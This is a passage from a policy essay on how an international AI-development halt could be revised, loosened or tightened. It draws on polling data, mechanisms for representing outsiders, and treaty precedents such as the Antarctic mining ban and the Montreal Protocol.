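The Illinois Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Olson v. Etheridge* (1997), replacing an 1884 rule under which the beneficiary's rights became fixed at once. According to Casebriefs' *Olson v. Etheridge*, the older rule was a problem because it seemed to restrict people's freedom to make contracts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted in 2004 that the beneficiary must act on the promise before learning of the change.

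Suppose the two neighbours on the hill promise the cottage tenants that both houses will stay at two storeys. The neighbours can jointly cancel the promise the next week, but if the tenants have already bought solar panels because of it, the neighbours need the tenants' consent to cancel it. If the neighbours made the promise only to each other and the tenants happened to benefit, the tenants have no claim under this rule.

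Drafters could borrow the reliance rule, although it does not bind governments. A country that gave up its own AI program because of the halt could receive a right to object to loosening, or at least enough notice to restart the program. The rule works less well for ordinary people, since a farmer may depend on the halt for survival without having bought, built or cancelled anything because of it. A reliance test would therefore favour outsiders with enough money and information to change their plans.

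### A ban that waits for science and the public

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep control of the result, and until development has "strong public buy-in". One copy of the statement has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. In its announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute complained that companies were going ahead without broad public consent.

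The two conditions apply only to lifting the ban, so they would not delay a tightening. They are also stricter than joint revision, since even a unanimous vote of the parties would not be enough to lift the ban. But the statement is a short public appeal and leaves open who would judge whether the conditions had been met and which country's public would have to agree.

Scientific consensus is the easier condition to define. A treaty could require, for example, that nine in ten qualified researchers put the chance of catastrophe below 1% under a specific development plan. Opinion has been far from that. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

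The result would depend on whom the survey included. AI researchers know the technology best, but many of them would gain from resuming development. A panel could instead review the evidence, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. But governments approve the summaries of that panel's reports line by line, and governments that want to loosen a halt should not control the wording of the safety finding that would allow it.

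Public buy-in is harder to measure because it can change quickly and depends on the question asked. Suppose a treaty required 60% support in a poll and true support was 58%. A poll with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points would show at least 60% about 9% of the time. A government that commissioned ten such polls would have about a 60% chance of getting at least one result of 60% or more. To prevent this, the treaty would have to specify the question, the pollster and the number of polls in advance.

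### What people tell pollsters about the speed of AI

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults that the polling centre AP-NORC conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026. Of those surveyed, 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, roughly a quarter said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was developing too quickly. The margin of error was 2.9 points.

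Earlier polls had similar results. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% held that view in February, while 19% were content with the pace, 2% wanted it faster and 16% were unsure. In a poll that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that majorities in every age group and among Democrats, Republicans and independents thought AI was moving too fast. Three weeks earlier, 71% of all respondents had said the same in answer to a similar question.

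A person can think that AI is moving too fast and want only better rules for chatbots, so these answers don't show that 64% of Americans want a halt. The Future of Life Institute's polling came closer to measuring support for a halt. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, it found 64% agreement with the statement's position and 5% support for the status quo. The match with AP-NORC's figure is a coincidence. The institute was campaigning for the statement, so its poll deserves more caution than one from a neutral pollster.

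Americans are only about 4% of the world's people. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI products brought more benefits than drawbacks. The question was not about the speed of AI development, and Ipsos's Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. Still, the gap suggests that a revision could have strong public support in one of the two leading countries but not in the other.

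### Whether governments speak for their citizens

The American polls give some reason to doubt a possible defense of ordinary treaty-making, that citizens already have a vote through their governments. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump has resisted a slowdown for fear of giving China an advantage. Only 31% of adults in the AP-NORC poll approved of Trump's handling of AI. Voters who disliked it had no obvious alternative, since 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, more than trusted either one.

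This gap may be smaller than it looks. Almost half the respondents thought competing with China should be a high priority for the government, so some of those who want AI to slow down may share Trump's reason for not slowing it. Respondents could ask for both a slowdown and competition with China without making the trade-off a government has to make.

The link is weaker in China, where citizens cannot vote the ruling party out of office. The Chinese government takes public anger into account, and it might reject a dangerous revision for that reason or because its leaders fear losing control. But other countries can learn little from its signature about what Chinese citizens would accept.

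*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that even democratic governments may become less responsive to their citizens. Governments now need people to do the work that generates tax revenue, staff offices and serve in armies. This gives citizens some power over their government between elections, because it is weakened if they stop cooperating. If AI systems did most of that work, a government could neglect its citizens with less risk to itself, even if no AI system rebelled and elections continued.

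About four fifths of US federal revenue comes from taxes on personal incomes and payrolls. If AI replaced much of this taxed work and the government taxed AI companies instead, its revenue might not fall. But the government would depend on a few companies, and when they asked it to loosen the agreement's cap, it would have more to lose by refusing them than by annoying voters.

The argument is a prediction, and it may underrate the strength of existing institutions. Norway stayed democratic after oil made it rich, though it already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil. People who lost their jobs to AI could still vote, and might vote more angrily. If the argument is right, however, each loosening of the halt that lets AI replace more labour would leave citizens with less influence over the next one. It would therefore be safer to give the public a formal role when the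 parties sign the agreement than later, when governments may have less reason to grant it.

### Ways to give outsiders a say

Amodei writes that society must have a say in how AI is used, and lists more time for public deliberation as a benefit of a slower pace. Drafters who agree with him could choose among several institutions, but none covers everyone affected.

| | What it can stop | Whom it leaves out |
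|---|---|---|
| **Legislative approval** | A loosening that the country's own government supports | Foreigners, future people, and citizens whose legislature cannot oppose the government |
| **Referendum** | A loosening that a majority of the country's voters reject | Foreigners, children and future people |
| **Citizens' assembly** | Nothing, unless the treaty gives it a power to delay or block | Nearly everyone, except through a small random sample |
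| **Seats for non-party states** | A loosening, if the seats carry votes | Future people, and citizens whose governments represent them badly |
| **Trustee** | Whatever the treaty allows, often only a delay | People whose interests the trustee misjudges |

Legislative approval is the most familiar check on revision. The US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 senators can block one if all 100 vote. But presidents make most international agreements without the Senate, and a change made by a council or technical body might never come before it. In China, the legislature's standing committee ratifies important treaties but is very unlikely to defy the leadership.

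A government that agrees to a revision without its legislature's approval may still bind its country. Under Article 46 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a state cannot get out of a treaty by showing that it broke its own rules on consent, unless the breach was obvious and the rule was fundamentally important. The halt agreement would be safer if it stated that no revision that loosens the halt takes effect until the members' legislatures have approved it.

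A referendum would let citizens vote directly on a revision, but neither the United States nor China has ever held a national one. Governments would also have to decide which citizens to ask. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998, which helped to end decades of violence in Northern Ireland, went to referendums there and in the Republic of Ireland. As *Democracy for the 21th Century* (2015) observes, citizens in the rest of the United Kingdom had only their government to represent them. The organisers could at least identify the two populations with most at stake, whereas everyone has a great deal at stake in a halt.

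A citizens' assembly can include foreigners more easily. Organisers choose ordinary people at random, give them time to question experts, and ask them for a recommendation. Ireland used an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair to consider its abortion law before the 2018 referendum. If an assembly on AI drew 100 people at random from the whole world, about 17 would come from China and four from the United States. If only those two countries could revise the agreement, the other 79 or so members would come from countries with no vote. The members would also know more about the proposal than most people who answer a poll. But a group this small could easily be unrepresentative, and governments or companies might put pressure on its members.

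Non-party states could elect a few members from among themselves to sit in the revising group. These states have diplomats and intelligence services, so they are harder to mislead than an assembly. But they are easier to bribe, because a great power can offer a small government trade or weapons for its vote, and the benefits may never reach the citizens who bear the risk.

Future people can take part only through somebody else. Some philosophers have suggested guardians who would vote on their behalf. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who can advise public bodies and review their decisions but cannot veto them. Israel's parliament created a stronger commissioner for future generations in 2001, with the power to demand time to comment on bills, but let the office lapse after one five-year term. The parties to a halt could likewise remove a trustee for future people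 who blocked a change they all wanted. The trustee would also have to guess whether future people would prefer an earlier cure for cancer or a lower risk of never existing.

### More vetoes, and publics that want the halt to end

The main practical objection is that outsiders would add vetoes to a process that may already have too many. Whether they would depends on the voting rule. Suppose five seats go to non-party states, and each state independently has a 90% chance of supporting a sound revision. If all five must consent, the revision has a 59% chance of passing this stage. If blocking it takes three refusals, the chance rises to 99%. Under the second rule, a majority of the outsiders could still stop a change they thought dangerous, but a single state could not hold out for payment.

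The drafters can also let outsiders vote only on changes that loosen the cap, so that an urgent tightening does not have to wait for an assembly to meet. Some outsiders may be harmed by a tighter cap, for example if it delays a medicine they need, and the parties should hear them, but such a delay is easier to correct than a catastrophe. A fixed cap also becomes looser in effect as training methods improve, so a right to block changes is not enough to protect outsiders. They would also need a right to propose a lower cap and make the parties vote on it.

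The public might also want the halt to end too soon. About half of American adults already consider technological innovation a high priority. If several years passed without a disaster, people might conclude that the danger had been exaggerated, even if the halt had prevented one. Companies and rival governments could encourage that belief.

Changes in public mood would be a serious problem if a public vote alone could lift the halt. If public support is only an extra condition, such changes cannot end the halt unless the parties also agree, though they may put pressure on the parties. Loosening the halt would also be easier to defend if an informed public had accepted it than if two governments had arranged it between themselves. But a majority cannot accept the risk of extinction on behalf of the minority or people not yet born, which is a good reason to also keep the Statement on Superintelligence's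 requirement of a scientific finding.

A frightened public might also make the opposite mistake and keep refusing after researchers had agreed that development was safe, and people with curable diseases would die in the meantime. To reduce that risk, a refusal by outsiders could lapse after a year unless they renewed it after hearing the new evidence.

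## Four sets of revision rules compared

A rule strict enough to stop a reckless change will usually stop some good changes too. To compare rules fairly, suppose that China and the 32 NATO members sign a halt with a cap on training compute, inspectors and penalties. The halt is the same each time except for its rules on revision and exit, which follow one of four designs:

- Exit on notice: any party may leave after twelve months' notice, and changing the terms takes every party's consent.
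- Unanimity: changing the terms takes every party's consent, and nobody may leave.
- Two-leader council: the United States and China change the terms by consensus, and nobody may leave.
- Split rule: two thirds of the parties can tighten the halt. Loosening it takes every party's consent, an independent finding that the change is safe, and a one-year delay. Nobody may leave.

The unanimity rule resembles the rule for revising the main text of the agreement in *If Anyone Builds It*. The council comes from Scher and colleagues, who combine it with a right to leave that imposes burdens on the party leaving. The calculations again assume that each party independently has a 95% chance of backing a sound change.

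### A party wants to race

Under exit on notice, a party that wants to race gives notice and can start a year later. If the United States and China each had a 5% chance per year of wanting to leave, there would be about a 10% chance per year that at least one of them did. Under the council, both would have to want to race in the same year, and the chance of that would be 0.25% if their decisions were independent. Scher and colleagues would let the council limit the yearly production of AI chips, partly so that a party that left would have fewer chips to race with.

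Under the other three designs, the party has to break the agreement, and the result depends on whether the others can catch and punish it. The council, as Scher and colleagues drafted it, is weak here because its members must agree before inspectors can make a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The United States or China could therefore veto an inspection of its own data centre.

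The draft has a partial remedy. Each of the two countries runs its own verification effort and receives everything the technical body learns. A party with credible evidence of a dangerous project may also act against the project without the council's permission, though the council reviews the action afterwards. This lets the suspect's rival respond, but also lets it judge the evidence for itself. Taking away the suspect's vote on inspections would be simpler.

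### The cap needs to change

When safety research makes it safe to lift the halt, the council has a 90% chance of agreeing to do so, compared with 18% for the 33 parties under unanimity. Under the split rule, the chance is 17% if the independent panel recognises a safe plan nine times in ten, and everyone then waits another year for the benefits.

Exit on notice also starts from 18%, but an impatient party can pressure a holdout by threatening to leave if the vote fails. If the party does leave, the result is a race instead of the supervised development that the research had made possible.

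The split rule does best when the cap needs tightening, because tightening takes only 22 of the 33 votes and is almost certain to pass. Even if each party had only a 75% chance of backing the change, it would pass 90% of the time. At the same 75%, the council would agree 56% of the time, and all 33 parties would agree about once in 13,000 votes.

But NATO's members outnumber China by 32 to one, so they could impose a tightening that hurt China most without its vote. China would presumably insist that the two-thirds majority include both leading states. If each were 95% likely to support a tightening, this would reduce the chance of passing it to 90%, the same as under the council. Making the split rule acceptable to China therefore removes much of its advantage in tightening, though smaller states still have more say than under the council.

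### The leaders want a change that harms outsiders

Suppose the United States and China both want a loosening that benefits them and endangers everyone else. Under the council, they can adopt it on their own. Under unanimity, they need 31 more signatures. If each of the other parties is as willing to sign as it would be for a sound change, they have a 20% chance of getting all 31. The real chance could be lower because the change is harmful, or higher because the two countries can pay or pressure their allies.

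The split rule adds the independent panel. If the panel approves one dangerous plan in ten, the chance falls to 2%. Under exit on notice, the other parties can refuse, but the two leaders can both leave and make their own agreement a year later.

| | One party wants to race | Lifting becomes safe | The cap needs tightening | Leaders want a harmful loosening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exit on notice** | It may race after a year | 18%, or a party leaves | 18%, or a party leaves | 20%, or the leaders leave |
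| **Unanimity** | It must break the agreement | 18% | 18% | 20% |
| **Two-leader council** | It must break the agreement, but a leader can veto inspections | 90% | 90% | Certain |
| **Split rule** | It must break the agreement | 17%, then a year's delay | Almost certain, or 90% if both leaders have a veto | 2%, then a year's delay |

An outsider who dislikes the council may still have reason to prefer it over exit on notice. Buchanan and Tullock compare a town where any resident can order road repairs at public expense with one where a single commissioner decides. The commissioner may favour some residents, but the average taxpayer pays less than when any resident can order repairs. Similarly, the council can restart AI development only if two governments agree, while exit on notice lets either one do so alone.

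### Larger groups take less risk and agree less often

A larger revising group will accept less risk, but it is also less likely to agree on anything. As before, the risk multiple is 1 divided by the group's share of the world's population, assuming the group receives all the benefit of loosening the agreement. Worldometer puts the 2026 shares at 17.0% for China and 4.2% for the United States.

| Revising group | Share of the world's people | Multiple of the risk a full count allows | Chance of unanimity at 95% each | Chance at 99% each |
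|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 21% | 4.7 | 90% | 98% |
| Ten most populous countries | 57% | 1.8 | 60% | 90% |
| China and all NATO members (33) | 29% | 3.5 | 18% | 72% |
| Nearly every country (194) | About 100% | 1 | 1 in 21,000 | 14% |

The last group is as large as the Paris Agreement, which has 194 parties by Finke's count. With 2023 populations, the multiple for China and NATO would be 3.4 instead of 3.5, because the population of the rest of the world has grown faster.

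Going from two states to these 33 reduces the multiple by about a quarter and the odds of agreement by four fifths. The ten most populous countries do better on both counts, but population is a poor guide to which countries can make a halt work. The ten include Ethiopia and Bangladesh but not the Netherlands, where ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced chips require.

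The model still omits benefits to outsiders, which would lower the multiples. It also omits the possibility that governments neglect their own citizens or people not yet born, which would raise the multiples. Finally, it assumes that members who gain from a change compensate those who lose. Without compensation, a group of 194 would be stricter than a full count requires, because any state that expected a loss would refuse the change.

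The odds are also calculated as if the governments decided independently. NATO allies influence one another, so they are more likely to agree than the 18% figure suggests. That influence also makes them a weaker check on an American proposal.

### The Antarctic mining ban

*The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, signed in Madrid in 1991 and in force since 1998, bans all mining-related activity in Antarctica except scientific research, and makes the ban hard to lift. Until 2048, all the consultative parties must agree to any amendment. These are the states whose research in Antarctica entitles them to vote, and there were 26 in 1991.

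Many people believe that the ban ends in 2048, which Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* calls a myth. It has no expiry date, but from 2048 any consultative party may call a review conference. Article 25 then sets these conditions for lifting the ban:

1. The conference must adopt the change by a majority of all parties, including three quarters of the 26 original consultative parties.
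2. Three quarters of the current consultative parties must ratify it, including all 26 original ones.
3. The change must include a binding legal regime for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions.
4. If the change has not taken effect three years after its adoption, any party may give notice and leave the protocol two years later.

The third condition stops the parties from lifting the ban without a replacement. A halt agreement could likewise keep its cap until rules for supervised development were in force. Scher and colleagues similarly list a globally monitored AI project among the possible conditions for ending the halt they propose.

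The United States demanded the exit clause. An earlier draft, from April 1991, had required every consultative party to agree to any change. The clause is a clever way to deal with holdouts. No state can use it until a conference has adopted a change by a large majority. After that, an original party that refuses to ratify can delay the change but cannot hold everyone to the ban forever.

However, a state that leaves can then mine without following the new rules the conference wrote. If a halt agreement copied this clause, any party could race five years after a large majority had voted for something much safer. A better clause would free parties from a holdout's veto only if they accepted the new rules.

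In 2023, states including China, Germany and Australia reaffirmed the mining ban in the Helsinki Declaration. Daily Maverick notes that the declaration is not binding and that the ban could come under pressure after 2048. The ban's survival so far is weak evidence that an AI halt would last, since mining under Antarctic ice would be extremely expensive and no country has been in a hurry to start. Fifty years is also far too long to wait for a review of AI limits. Both MIRI drafts call for review conferences every three years, but these can only assess the agreement.

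### Ozone limits that bind a dissenting minority

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and it lets a majority change the limits for everyone. The United Nations Environment Programme's copy of the text, *Article 2*, sets out the procedure. An adjustment must be based on expert assessments, and the parties must receive the proposal at least six months before they meet. They must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, two thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds all parties, normally six months after they receive notice.

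According to UNEP, the requirement for two majorities replaced a rule that the two-thirds majority represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. If a halt agreement used the older rule with computing power in place of consumption, a country with more than half of the parties' AI chips could block every tightening. Requiring a majority in each of two groups protects each group from being outvoted by the other, whatever its size.

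The parties have used the procedure often. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from the meetings in 1992, 1995 and 1997, among others. The parties have traditionally reached consensus without a vote, perhaps because a party gains little by holding out when the others can outvote it.

The protocol is only a partial precedent for the split rule. Any party may adopt stricter limits by itself, but the article allows a majority to relax limits as well as tighten them. Adding a new chemical requires a separate amendment procedure, so a country that joins has some idea of what a majority can do to it. An outvoted party may also leave on a year's notice after an initial period, which the split rule would not allow.

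A split rule also has to define tightening. Suppose a proposal lowers the general cap but lets medical developers exceed it. Scher and colleagues would allow the technical body to make such exceptions for activities it considers safe, subject to the council's veto. A split rule would be safer if it treated any change that permits something previously forbidden as a loosening, even if the rest of the change is strict. A real tightening can also be unfair. A limit on new AI chips would hurt a country still building up its stock more than one that already had plenty.

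### What delay, publication and an independent finding add

Delaying an approved loosening of the agreement gives people time to discover that it is a mistake. Suppose one approved loosening in ten is a mistake that would do 100 units of harm, and researchers have a 40% chance of exposing it within a year. A one-year delay then prevents 0.1 × 0.4 × 100, or 4, units of harm on average. Nine times in ten the delay postpones a safe change, so it is worthwhile if postponing a safe change for a year does less than about 4.4 units of harm. This assumes that a party can withdraw its consent during the year. If consent is final, the change may take effect even after everyone learns that it is a mistake.

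Governments can evade a delay by approving a loosening before they need it. If they approved one every year as a precaution, the waiting period would already be over whenever they wanted to loosen the agreement. An approval should therefore lapse if nobody acts on it within a few months. Parties can also use the year's delay to prepare for a race, as they can with a notice period.

Publication lets people outside the revising group help find mistakes. Under the Antarctic protocol, a country sponsoring a project that may have more than a minor or transitory impact must circulate a draft evaluation, make it public and allow 90 days for comments. The parties can consider the draft at their next meeting, but this cannot delay the project for more than 15 months. The final evaluation must address the comments and be published at least 60 days before work begins.

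A country that still wants to proceed can do so, and it may have written the evaluation itself. The committee that advises the meeting is made up of the parties' representatives, so it is not independent either. The protocol also waives the procedure in emergencies. Under a halt with the same exception, a government could call a rival's progress an emergency and skip publication when outside criticism would be most useful.

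Secrecy is a harder problem for AI than for Antarctic research stations, because a full report on why a new training method is safe might teach others how to use it. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body may share detailed test results with the public if this seems necessary to reduce the chance of extinction, which leaves a lot to one official's judgement. The parties could publish a summary and show the full evidence to experts chosen by states outside the revising group.

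An independent finding adds a judgement from people who do not gain from the change. Finke considers two questions the parties could put to a council of experts. They could ask how likely a catastrophe is over, say, 25 years if development resumes, compared with if the halt continues. Or they could ask whether developers have solved specific problems, such as proving mathematically that a system will stay within safe limits.

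A narrow question is easier to answer, but it is also easier to get a favorable answer without making AI safe. Finke describes an attempt to build a system that resists misuse. Testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking it, and none of them got harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Even an honest, independent panel would have wrongly concluded that the system resisted misuse if it had reported after the first round.

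The parties can also capture a panel through appointments. In the later MIRI draft, the two-member council appoints the head of the technical body for four years and may renew the term once. Either country could block a second term, so a head who wanted one would try not to annoy either. A single long term would remove this incentive. Letting outside states choose some of the panel would help too, though companies and governments could still offer its members jobs or research money. If a panel has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous plan, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five independent attempts will succeed. The parties should therefore not be free to keep resubmitting a plan until the panel approves it.

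### Why states may refuse to be bound

Finke thinks states may object even to an honest panel. They may worry about unemployment while the experts focus on rogue AI, or they may be more or less cautious than the experts about the same risk. They would then see the panel's power as a loss of sovereignty and be less likely to join. Under the split rule, the panel can block a loosening of the agreement but cannot force one, which should worry cautious governments less than eager ones.

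There is a more serious objection to majority voting on tightening. A country that loses a vote on ozone has to find another refrigerant, often with extra time to comply if it is a developing country, but one that loses a vote on AI may believe it has lost the means to defend itself. It may then ignore the result, as Maggi and Morelli's model suggests, and its rivals will expect that when they decide whether to keep their own promises.

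If the parties would sign either design, the choice between the split rule and the two-leader council depends on how bad a harmful loosening is compared with a missed chance to lift the halt safely. According to the figures in the comparison, the council misses 10% of safe opportunities and permits every harmful loosening its members want. The split rule misses 83% of the safe opportunities and permits 2% of the harmful loosenings.

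If the two situations are equally likely, the split rule has the lower expected loss whenever a harmful loosening is more than about three quarters as bad as a missed opportunity. If safe opportunities are a hundred times as common, a harmful loosening has to be about 75 times as bad. Someone who fears extinction will think it is far worse than that, but someone who trusts the two governments, or who has an illness that better AI might cure, could reasonably prefer the council.

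The split rule is better than unanimity at tightening the agreement and at stopping a bargain between the leaders, but it adds a year's delay and makes it slightly less likely that the halt will be lifted when that is safe. Exit on notice protects a halt least once it is in force, but a government that expects to change its mind about AI may refuse to sign anything else.
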